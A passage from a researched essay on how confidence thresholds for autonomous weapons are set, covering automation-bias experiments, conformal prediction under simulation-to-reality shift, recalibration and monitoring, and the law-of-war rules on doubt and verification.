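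If jamming cuts the link, the weapon can't refer the decision to a person, so the calculation lowers the threshold for attacking from 0.999 back to 0.99. A designer who doesn't want the weapon to attack at lower confidence when it loses contact would have to override the calculation and make the weapon hold fire.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested referral in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the software decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the software's prediction. People gave too little weight to the predictions overall, and they made less effort when a prediction was confident. Fact-checking errors can be corrected later, unlike a mistaken strike, so the finding supports referring uncertain cases to people more than it supports letting a weapon act on confident ones without human review.

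### Do people overrule the machine?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that participants in a simulated drone mission had a strong tendency to defer to a robot. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

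When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory changed their identification in 58 percent of cases, and 423 people online did so in 67 percent. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. A version of the robot that communicated only through a text box during the task was almost as persuasive. But the participants were students and online volunteers, not soldiers, and they could not look at the symbol again to check their identification.

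Future officers did better on a task they could check. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). When an algorithm gave wrong advice, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the others about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested than to whether it was a machine.

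Both groups often kept a wrong answer when the algorithm had given them the right one, though this may reflect confidence in what they saw more than distrust of machines. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

In an Australian experiment, labels like those a detector produces made no statistically significant difference to how often people chose correctly whether to fire. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops with either a weapon or a phone or camera. Participants clicked a mouse to fire. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones, and some had none. The team had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and participants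 could see for themselves what the stranger was holding. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite of deference. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. This doesn't show that explanations prevent false engagements, because people can approve more strikes without judging targets more accurately.

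People deferred to the machine most when they had nothing to check it against and least when they could see the answer, which helps explain why these results differ. The differences between students and soldiers probably matter too. This pattern of deference is a problem for a weapon that refers uncertain cases to an operator, because the software tends to be uncertain about objects that are distant, blurred or half hidden, and the operator sees the same poor image.

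Experience only partly protects people from following a system's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a civilian test in which radiologists rated mammograms with help from a supposed AI system that had been right ten times in a row. When it then gave wrong advice, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent, and that of inexperienced ones from 80 to 20 percent. Operators of a weapon that is nearly always right could come to rely on it in the same way. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

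Crews operating real weapons have trusted automation both too much and too little. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* links excessive trust in automation to the American Patriot air-defence system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

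Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think about a case before they receive the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. Either would be easy to build into a referral screen, which could show the image first and the label and score afterwards. The evidence they cite comes from a study of meal planning, so someone would have to test these methods with soldiers under time pressure.

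### Who sets the threshold, and at what value?

No engagement threshold for any autonomous weapon seems to have been published, although a hard-to-find manual or contract may contain one. Official American documents give a goal without a number. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the United Nations talks, explains that the American rules aim to "minimize the probability" of unintended engagements. The 2023 directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, which refers to assurance from training and procedures rather than a model's score.

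The closest thing to a disclosure concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to search for suspected fighters in Gaza and recommend people as targets. Early press reports described officers approving its recommendations within seconds. Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They give no figure for those levels. If they are right, commanders influenced a threshold, although for recommendations rather than for a weapon that attacks by itself. JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, states that only a commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli military.

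An engineer could easily make this decision without noticing. If the scores are calibrated and the weapon attacks when a score exceeds *t*, the cost rule implies that a false engagement is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a correct attack is good. An engineer who changes a default from 0.90 to 0.95 because it looks better on a test set has raised that ratio from 9 to 19.

Oktenli proposes that militaries prescribe a process for setting the threshold instead of one universal number. Developers would write down what must be true before the weapon may track, recommend or attack, and lawyers and commanders would see these conditions before it enters service. This seems sensible because the same threshold can be strict for one model and lax for another. For the same reason, outsiders would learn little if militaries published only the threshold. They would learn more from the false engagement rate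 for each kind of protected object and the test conditions.

### Weapons hold, tight or free

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, would let commanders vary a weapon's permission with its surroundings. In The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, he proposes using three orders that air-defence crews already know:

- Weapons hold: attack only in self-defence or on a specific order.
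- Weapons tight: attack only what you have positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: attack anything you have not positively identified as friendly.

Thibeau's examples, in the version The Blaze republished, are the Taiwan Strait and central Tehran. In the strait, he thinks weapons tight or weapons free is defensible for attacks on warships in a declared war zone with little civilian traffic. In Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, he would require weapons hold, under which a person authorises each attack and the weapon is no longer autonomous.

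The base-rate calculation supports stricter rules where targets are rare. If 50 warships and five merchant ships were in an area, the software with a 1 percent false engagement rate would make nearly all its attacks on warships. But the Taiwan Strait is one of the world's busiest shipping routes in peacetime, so the example applies only if most merchant ships have left.

The orders don't replace the threshold, because someone still has to decide what score counts as "positively identified". Under weapons tight, the software ignores an object it can't recognise, but under weapons free it attacks any object it doesn't recognise as friendly. That could include a hospital ship or a fishing boat that isn't on the list of friendly vessels. A human crew under the same order can still notice the fishing nets and hold fire.

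Thibeau argues that the public can trust commanders with this choice because it already trusts them to make it for human crews. He adds that the commander who sets weapons free is responsible for the consequences of that order. This is an advantage over a default value set in software, but responsibility after the fact doesn't help a commander who has no reliable estimate of how many civilians are in the area.

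### Can a life be entered as a cost?

Some people reject the cost rule, however carefully anyone chooses the numbers, because it lets a large enough military gain outweigh a civilian's life. If *C* = 99*B*, the threshold is 0.99, but for a target worth ten times as much it falls to 99/109, or about 0.91. People in a vehicle that resembles the valuable target then lose protection because of what someone else's vehicle is worth. The attacker also chooses both *B* and *C*, even though civilians bear the risk.

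Defenders of the rule answer that any threshold below 1 allows some false engagements, so a military that refuses to name a ratio still acts as if it had one, and others can't criticise the ratio unless it is stated. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't prove that lives can be given a numerical value. A criminal court can demand proof beyond reasonable doubt without calculating what a conviction is worth, and it doesn't convict on weaker evidence when the crime is worse. A weapon's threshold could likewise be a standard of evidence that stays the same however valuable the target is.

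The threshold can be set by capping the rate of false engagements. This avoids having to decide how much worse a false engagement is than a missed target, but someone still has to choose the cap. The cap also has to hold separately for each kind of protected object, because the average rate can be low even when the rate for a rare kind is high.

Officers asked for the ratio may not give a stable answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. After an adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Human and robot advisers had about the same effect. The cadets were comparing lives with lives, and weighing lives against a destroyed launcher is unlikely to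 be easier.

The two positions can be combined. A military could fix a minimum threshold as a standard of evidence and use the cost rule only to raise it, for example near a hospital. A target's value could then never reduce the protection of the people around it. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have proposed something similar for strikes that software recommends. They would presume an attack illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed limit. Shereshevsky concedes that such limits could encourage the defending side to place its soldiers among civilians. A fixed minimum would also keep the attacker from engaging some real targets, and the pressure to lower it would be greatest when those targets are about to fire.

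## Does a threshold set in simulation hold on real data?

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of experimental software that searched for surface-to-surface missiles. The software did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

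The published account doesn't include the number of images, what counted as a right answer, how the Air Force measured confidence or whether the software had an engagement threshold. It also doesn't specify whether the training images were real or simulated. The same Defense One article discusses synthetic training images, but only as a general trend. When Air Force Times retold the story in 2026, it described the 25 percent as the result "in real conditions", which goes beyond what Simpson described. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change lowered the accuracy.

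Suppose that 90 percent was the average confidence. Even if every correct answer scored the maximum of 1, the wrong answers must have averaged at least

(0.90 − 0.25 × 1)/0.75 ≈ 0.87.

This still doesn't show whether a higher threshold would have helped. If the correct answers scored 1 and the wrong ones 0.87, a threshold of 0.95 would have stopped every error. If the correct and wrong answers all scored 0.90, no threshold could have separated them.

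### How conformal prediction sets a cut-off

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a cut-off that comes with a guarantee. It works with any trained model:

1. Set aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Measure the model's error on each one, for example the angle between an object's estimated and true orientation.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent guarantee, take the error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
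4. Around each new answer, draw a region that reaches as far as the cut-off.

With 1,000 images, the cut-off is the 901st smallest error. If that error is 29 degrees, the software reports every new orientation as its estimate give or take 29 degrees. The region covers the truth whenever the new error is no larger than the cut-off.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order, so it has a probability of at least 901/1,001, or just over 90 percent, of falling within the cut-off. This holds even for a poor model, though its regions will be wide.

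The ranking argument requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probability of any result. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) explains why simulation breaks this condition. Synthetic images differ from real ones, so a cut-off taken from synthetic errors tends to be too small for real images, but the prediction regions still look normal.

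For a classifier, the error can be 1 minus the model's confidence in the true class. The region is then a list of possible classes, and a weapon could hold fire unless the list contains only "launcher". Even a valid guarantee would apply to the average over all images, not specifically to the images that lead to an attack. Suppose the lists for 900 of 1,000 images include the true class, as guaranteed, and 200 images get a list containing only "launcher". All 100 failures could be among those 200, and half of the attacks would then be false engagements.

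### Spacecraft under two kinds of light

The clearest tests of a threshold set in simulation come from spaceflight. A spacecraft approaching a satellite to repair it has to estimate the satellite's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. There are hardly any labelled photographs from orbit, so developers train the software on synthetic images. The public dataset SPEED+ contains about 60,000 synthetic images of one satellite and about 9,500 real photographs of a mock-up in a laboratory. Some of the photographs were taken in diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and others in a harsh beam, like direct sunlight.

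Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained a simple network on 28,000 of the synthetic images and used 1,000 others to calibrate regions with a 90 percent guarantee. Part of the network had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and Dolgov either left that part fixed or retrained its last stage on the synthetic images. Some versions were also trained on images with random changes in brightness, contrast, blur, noise and glare. Dolgov ran each version three times, and the ranges below come from those runs.

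| Version of the network | Rotation errors covered, synthetic images | Real images, diffuse light | Real images, harsh light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage retrained, images unchanged | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Last stage retrained, images varied | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |
| Fixed, images unchanged | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Fixed, images varied | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |

The guarantee held almost exactly on new synthetic images but not on real ones. On real images, the retrained networks' regions covered 21 to 38 percent of rotation errors under diffuse light and only 9 to 15 percent under harsh light, where a navigation system that relied on them would usually have been misled.

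The fixed networks seem to do better only because their regions were so wide. Each region contained between 42 and 56 percent of all possible orientations, which is too imprecise to steer by. Widening the regions of the retrained networks has the same drawback. The region for the version trained on unchanged images would have to grow from about 29 degrees to about 160 degrees to cover 90 percent of errors in harsh light, and it would then contain 78 percent of all orientations.

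Distance also affected coverage. In harsh light, the same version's position regions covered 58 percent of the nearest fifth of the satellites and 0.1 percent of the farthest fifth.

Dolgov also tried using unlabelled real images to recalculate the averages, recorded during training, that a network uses to standardise its internal values. Errors fell in every version tested, but coverage rose only to 24–40 percent in diffuse light and 11–20 percent in harsh light, because the cut-off was still based on errors on synthetic images.

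One independent researcher did this work, using a deliberately simple network and small images. The regions were also the same width for every image, so they could not widen for difficult ones.

### Calibrating on images that look real

Chenni and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, used the same image collection with a more accurate network and regions that widen when the network is less confident. The network locates 11 fixed points on the satellite, and the software draws a circle around each and keeps every pose that would put all 11 points inside their circles. If no pose fits, the empty result at least warns the operator. In a silent failure, some poses fit but the true one is not among them.

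The team changed the calibration images to prevent silent failures. They did not retrain the network. They trained a translation model on synthetic images and unlabelled real ones until it could redraw a synthetic image with the light, noise and surfaces of a real one. The satellite stays in the same place, so the original label remains correct. The table shows the results for one of the two translation models they tried, with silent failures in brackets.

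| Coverage aimed for | Synthetic calibration, diffuse light | Synthetic calibration, harsh light | Translated calibration, diffuse light | Translated calibration, harsh light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% (8.0%) | 66.0% (18.1%) | 93.6% (2.9%) | 92.9% (2.9%) |
| 80% | 31.2% (41.3%) | 10.6% (40.9%) | 92.8% (2.2%) | 91.3% (2.6%) |
| 70% | 10.4% (43.5%) | 1.5% (26.0%) | 92.1% (1.3%) | 87.9% (3.1%) |

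With translated images, coverage exceeded all three targets, and silent failures never rose above 3.3 percent with either model. The synthetic calibration failed, but a developer who checked only the 95 percent target would have concluded that the simulation was good enough, because coverage of real images at that setting was almost 97 percent.

The improvement made the regions much larger. In the team's example images at the 90 percent setting, the typical radius of the circles grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. There is also no longer a formal guarantee. Coverage can still fall short by as much as the difference between the error distributions on translated and real images, which nobody can measure without labelled real images. The translation models were also trained on photographs taken in the same laboratory conditions as the test, and a mission might not have photographs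 that match its own conditions.

In this study, regions calibrated on synthetic images for 90 percent coverage achieved 66 percent on photographs taken in harsh light. With Dolgov's retrained networks, coverage was at most 15 percent. Both studies used the same photographs, so the difference must come from the networks and the way each study drew its regions. A developer therefore can't apply a correction factor from one system to another.

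### From spacecraft to targeting

In both studies, the software estimated the pose of a single known satellite. It did not have to identify the object or distinguish military vehicles from ambulances or tractors. Neither study set an engagement threshold, so their percentages are not estimates of how often a weapon would attack the wrong vehicle.

The ranking argument applies here too because it doesn't depend on the task. If a developer sets a threshold so that 1 percent of simulated non-targets pass, that limit holds in the field only if real non-targets score like the simulated ones. If real non-targets, such as tractors, score higher, more than 1 percent will pass.

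Image translation might carry over as well, since an image of a launcher still shows a launcher after a program adds dust and haze. But a translation that preserves a satellite's outline could still blur the faded red cross on an ambulance. Image translation also needs recent footage of the area and may fail on vehicle types missing from that footage.

Classifiers trained on synthetic images can be well calibrated on real ones. According to *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), classifiers trained on images from diffusion models were mostly well calibrated on ordinary photographs and, to some extent, on cartoons and sketches. They were poorly calibrated on a collection of unusually difficult photographs, but so were classifiers trained on real images. The diffusion models had learned from pictures on the web, where photographs, cartoons and sketches are all common. Developers simulating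 an enemy's new launcher don't have a comparable supply of real examples.

### When a higher threshold doesn't help

Raising the threshold to compensate for doubts about the simulation makes attacks more accurate only if wrong calls tend to have lower scores than correct ones. Suppose the higher threshold keeps a share *a* of the correct calls and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The number of false engagements per correct attack is then multiplied by *b*/*a*, so it falls only if *b* is smaller than *a*.

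The invented figures below start with 100 objects that the software calls launchers with a score above 0.90, of which 50 are launchers. They show how many correct and wrong calls remain above each threshold in three situations.

| Engagement threshold | Wrong calls score lower | Wrong calls score the same | Wrong calls score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 correct, 50 wrong | 50 correct, 50 wrong | 50 correct, 50 wrong |
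| 0.95 | 40 correct, 15 wrong | 30 correct, 30 wrong | 25 correct, 35 wrong |
| 0.99 | 25 correct, 2 wrong | 10 correct, 10 wrong | 8 correct, 16 wrong |

If wrong calls score lower than correct ones, the share of attacks that are false drops from 50 to 7 percent. If they score the same, it stays at 50 percent, and if they score higher, it rises to 67 percent. In the middle column, where they score the same, a threshold of 0.99 still reduces the number of false engagements from 50 to 10, because the weapon attacks less often. But a loitering munition may keep searching until an object passes the threshold, and then half of the munitions that attack would still hit the wrong object.

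A change in conditions can make confidence scores too high without changing their order. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about videos. When the model was given only a third of the frames, its confidence fell only modestly. Its more confident answers were still more reliable, so a stricter threshold would have worked.

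Under other shifts, more confident answers may no longer be more likely to be correct. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks on civilian satellite and aerial images to which they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clear images to 34 percent under medium cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest. Confidence fell much less. On clear images, discarding the least confident 10 percent of answers raised accuracy on the rest. As the cloud or noise got worse, this gain shrank to nothing, and for a few networks discarding those answers slightly lowered accuracy.

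A weapon might discard far more than 10 percent. However, Lehmann and colleagues also used a measure that combines all possible cut-offs, and it was about five times worse under medium cloud than on clear images. Stricter thresholds would therefore have lost much of their value too. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also reports that holding back uncertain answers removed fewer of the errors as images became less familiar, both for altered everyday photographs and for cancer images from a hospital whose data the model had not seen.

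Temperature scaling, which adjusts all scores by a single number, did not improve calibration on the cloudy images. Lehmann and colleagues chose that number using 400 clear images, since a developer wouldn't have labelled images of the new conditions. For networks first trained on satellite or aerial images, the calibration error under medium cloud was 0.400 before the adjustment and 0.403 after it.

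A developer also could not avoid the problem by picking the best-calibrated network beforehand, because the 16 networks' calibration ranking on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under medium cloud. Motion blur did much less damage than cloud or noise. All three were artificial, and the team trained only the last part of each network, so fully trained networks could behave differently.

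### Recalibrating on real images

The most direct remedy is to choose the threshold again using labelled real images from the place where the weapon will operate. If the scores are too high but still rank correct identifications above wrong ones, this yields a threshold that works. If the scores no longer reliably rank them that way, no threshold will meet the requirement, and the weapon isn't fit for that setting.

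*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports a small experiment on how many labelled images are needed to set a threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate. The network sorted everyday photographs into ten classes and was right 93 percent of the time. For each candidate threshold, Gogulapati counted the errors among the accepted answers and calculated an upper limit for the true error rate, allowing for chance and for the number of rules tried. With 1,000 labelled images, one confidence-based rule could guarantee an error rate of at most 5 percent while accepting 85 percent of new images. The actual error rate on the accepted images was 2 percent. With only 250 labelled images, two of the five kinds of score could not support the 5 percent guarantee at any threshold.

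As with conformal prediction, this guarantee applies only to images similar to those in the calibration set, and Gogulapati tested no others. The calibration set must also have the same base rate as the field, which few armies know in advance.

Developers also want real images for training. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained a network to recognise ten types of military vehicle in radar images. The network was right on 43 percent of real images after training on synthetic ones alone, and on 86 percent after the team added 250 real images. A developer can't use the same 250 images to set the threshold, because the network has already adapted to them and would seem more reliable than it is. With so few images, splitting them between the two tasks would make the model less accurate and the threshold less trustworthy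 than if either had used them all.

### Combining several models

An ensemble is a group of models whose answers the software averages. The models usually train on the same images from different random starting points, so each makes some mistakes of its own. Averaging removes many of those mistakes, and disagreement among the models can serve as a warning.

Flynn and colleagues tested ensembles of 25 networks. With 250 real images in the training set, accuracy rose from 86 percent for one network to 92 percent for the ensemble. With only synthetic images, it fell from 43 percent for one network to 35 percent for the ensemble. The team attributed the drop to individual networks so poor that combining them reinforced their errors. The single network trained on synthetic images strongly favoured a few vehicle types. If most networks in an ensemble share such a preference, averaging their outputs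 makes the ensemble choose the wrong type more consistently.

The satellite test results were also mixed. Ensembles of five reduced the calibration error somewhat under medium cloud, but large errors remained. For one network, the ensemble improved calibration under medium cloud but worsened it under the heaviest cloud.

Agreement among models trained in the same simulator is weak evidence that a classification is correct, as is agreement among successive frames of one video. Models trained in different simulators might make more varied errors, but every simulator may omit the same object, such as a modified bus.

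### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Software can also check whether an object resembles anything in the training set and abstain if it doesn't. Flynn and colleagues built this check into their networks by including three further vehicle types in training as examples of what to reject. The training rule rewarded strong internal responses to the ten target types and weak responses to these three. The software then rejected any vehicle that produced a response below a cut-off. They tested the check on other vehicle types that the networks had never seen.

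With 250 real images and 25 networks, a randomly chosen target had a stronger response than a randomly chosen unknown vehicle about 95 percent of the time. That is good separation, but overall accuracy was only 74 percent when rejecting an unknown vehicle counted as correct, largely because the software labelled many unknown vehicles as one of two target types. A second network that weighed the 25 answers raised accuracy to 76 percent. The team took the cut-off from a ROC curve for targets and unknown vehicles, and drawing that curve requires examples of the unknown vehicles.

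Other methods measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains that these methods are based on the assumption that images farther from the training data are more likely to be misclassified. For a weapon, this assumption can fail both ways. A muddy launcher may lie far from the clean simulated ones, and the tractor with the long trailer may lie close to them. In Gogulapati's experiment, distance was worse than confidence alone at identifying errors, and adding it to the other scores reduced the number of answers the software could safely accept. But that test used familiar kinds of image, and distance may be more useful for unfamiliar ones.

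Lehmann and colleagues consider internal features a more promising warning signal than confidence. In their own measurements, however, cloud, noise and blur changed the features comparatively little in networks first trained on satellite or aerial images, although those networks lost as much accuracy as the others. A detector based on feature changes might therefore react too weakly in these networks.

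A familiarity check based on simulated images may reject every real image, in which case the weapon would never attack. The developer then has to relax the cut-off until images of real launchers pass, which again requires labelled real images.

### Reweighting the simulated images

If the simulator contains the right conditions in the wrong proportions, a developer can correct the proportions by weighting the simulated images. Each image's weight is how common such images are in the field divided by how common they are in the simulation. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists this method among the remedies for distribution shift.

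Suppose that snow appears in 5 percent of the simulated images but in half of the real ones, and that at the chosen threshold the weapon would attack 20 percent of non-targets in snow and 1 percent elsewhere. The simulated test gives a false engagement rate of

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%.

With a weight of 10 for snow and about 0.53 for everything else, the estimate becomes 10.5 percent, which is the rate to expect in the field. The developer can then raise the threshold before anyone uses the weapon. But if the simulated test has 1,000 images, the 50 with snow now carry half of the total weight, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 190 equally weighted images.

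Conformal prediction has a weighted version that works on the same principle. Both methods require the simulated and real images to overlap. If none of the simulator's snow images resembles a real snowy field, there is no image to give extra weight to. Dolgov names weighted conformal prediction as a possible next step for the spacecraft but did not test it, because the synthetic and real images barely overlap. Reweighting is therefore better suited to correcting for an unusual mix of weather or terrain than to closing the gap between synthetic and real images.

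### Monitoring a weapon in use

Once a system is in use, software can compare incoming images with the calibration images and raise an alarm when they differ. This needs no labels, but the alarm shows only that the images have changed, not that the model has become less accurate. Heavy snow may alter every image without affecting the model's ability to recognise a tank. A newly arrived fleet of converted ambulances may hardly change the image statistics, so the alarm could miss it even if the model misidentifies the vehicles.

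A method called adaptive conformal inference goes further and adjusts the cut-off after each result. If α is the error rate that the developer is prepared to accept, the software works with a current value α_t and updates it by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 after an error and 0 after a success, and γ sets the size of the steps. An error lowers α_t, which makes the software more cautious, and a success relaxes it slightly. Over time, the error rate settles near α even if conditions change. But the method has to be told after each case whether the answer was right, and Dolgov rules it out for the spacecraft because a navigator in orbit receives no such labels.

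A weapon may not get labels for what it hit, because the attack often destroys the evidence. A second drone may film a burning vehicle without showing what kind it was, and witnesses may be unable or afraid to report. Labeling also requires investigators. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in 2026 that US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties had shrunk from ten people to one. Those cuts didn't concern an autonomous weapon, but they affect the kind of work that would supply its labels.

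Missing labels do more harm if the software counts every strike without a reported error as a success. With α at 0.10 and γ at 0.01, each such strike raises α_t by 0.001. After 100 of them, α_t would reach 0.20 and the software would aim for 80 percent coverage instead of 90, even if many of those strikes had hit civilians. An army that updates a threshold this way should count a strike as a success only after someone has confirmed what it hit.

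Objects that the weapon did not attack usually go unlabeled, so the returned data contain little information about missed targets. Unarmed flights can fill part of this gap. A scout drone running the same recognition model can fly over the area and record which objects it would have attacked, and people can check those decisions before any weapon uses the threshold. But the results may not hold after the enemy changes its camouflage.

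## How certain must an attacker be under the law of war?

Developers can measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong object at a given threshold, but the law of war sets no acceptable error rate. Attackers must check what they are attacking and hold back when in doubt, but they have to judge for themselves how much doubt is too much. Lawyers disagree about where that limit lies and whether a commander can set it before launch for everything the weapon will encounter.

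### The rules on doubt

Most of the written rules are in the First Additional Protocol, the 1977 treaty that also contains the rule of distinction. Four of its articles bear on an engagement threshold:

- Article 50: if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one.
- Article 52: if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it is not.
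- Article 57: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are lawful. They must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that an objective is not military or has special protection.
- Article 41: nobody may attack a person whom they recognise, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. This covers prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape.

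Article 52 is an imperfect fit for confidence scores because it concerns doubt about how an object is being used. For example, an attacker may know that a building is a house but doubt what people are using it for. A score of 0.80 for "launcher" reflects doubt about whether the object is a launcher or something else, such as a tractor. That kind of doubt falls mainly under the duty to verify.

Verification can fail even when people choose every target. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017, according to an article on the legal website Just Security. They found that one in five killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead had been close to a lawful target, but many seem to have died because faulty or outdated intelligence led attackers to mistake civilians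 for fighters. A weapon's error rate should therefore be compared with that of human attackers.

### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine, so it covers the strike in Zaporizhzhia. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not joined. Customary law still requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it is less clear whether it also requires them to presume that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated in September 2026 that accepting a text on autonomous weapons did not mean accepting its rules as settled customary law for states outside the protocol.

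The US Department of Defense used to deny in its law of war manual that customary international law contains any presumption of civilian status. Since a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they decide in good faith on the information they have, according to the new version as quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute. The commentary treats the argument over the presumption as largely settled in practice, because attackers must identify a target as military anyway. It considers the harder question to be when uncertainty becomes so great that an attack is unlawfully indiscriminate.

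### Why the rules contain no number

If "doubt" meant any doubt at all, the threshold would have to be 1, and hardly any attack would be lawful. States have therefore read the word less strictly. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption in Article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. A threshold below 0.5 would be hard to defend, because the weapon would attack objects that are probably not targets, but neither test specifies which value from 0.5 to 1 is required.

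The duty to verify is also hard to express as a number because it concerns how hard an attacker tries as well as how sure the attacker ends up. "Feasible" usually means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. For example, two units might each have a detection with a score of 0.95, but one has a scout drone overhead that could look at the vehicle from the other side within a minute, while the other has no means of checking further. A fixed threshold treats the two cases alike, even though the first unit probably has to take that look before it attacks and the second may not have to do anything more.

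Article 41 leaves unclear who should recognise a surrender if nobody is watching. A better reading is that the fault lies in the earlier choice to send a weapon that can't detect a surrender to a place where soldiers were likely to give up, since Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. A defender of the weapon could argue that nobody should have recognised the surrender because no video reached the operator, but that would reward armies for using such weapons.

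### Can "reasonable certainty" be a probability?

Lawyers often describe the standard as "reasonable certainty". The argument for expressing it as a number is much the same as that for stating a cost ratio openly, because the software applies a threshold anyway.

Any confidence threshold has to apply to the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* discusses a proposal to relax an American counter-terrorism policy that had required "near certainty" that a particular individual was present before a strike. The article argues that lowering this standard to "reasonable certainty" raised no problem under the law of armed conflict, because it concerned only that individual's presence. If everyone in the group is an enemy fighter, the law permits the strike even if the wanted person is probably absent. Conversely,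 a weapon's software may identify a vehicle as an armoured carrier with 99 percent confidence but have no information about whether the crew has surrendered, so there can be serious legal doubt despite the high score.

A probability can also be high without any evidence about the particular object. Suppose that 95 of every 100 vehicles on a certain road at night belong to the enemy's army. Before anyone looks, the odds that the next vehicle is military are 19 to 1. A camera then takes a blurred image of a kind that civilian vehicles produce twice as often as military ones, which halves the odds:

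19 × 1/2 = 9.5, or a probability of 9.5/10.5 ≈ 0.905.

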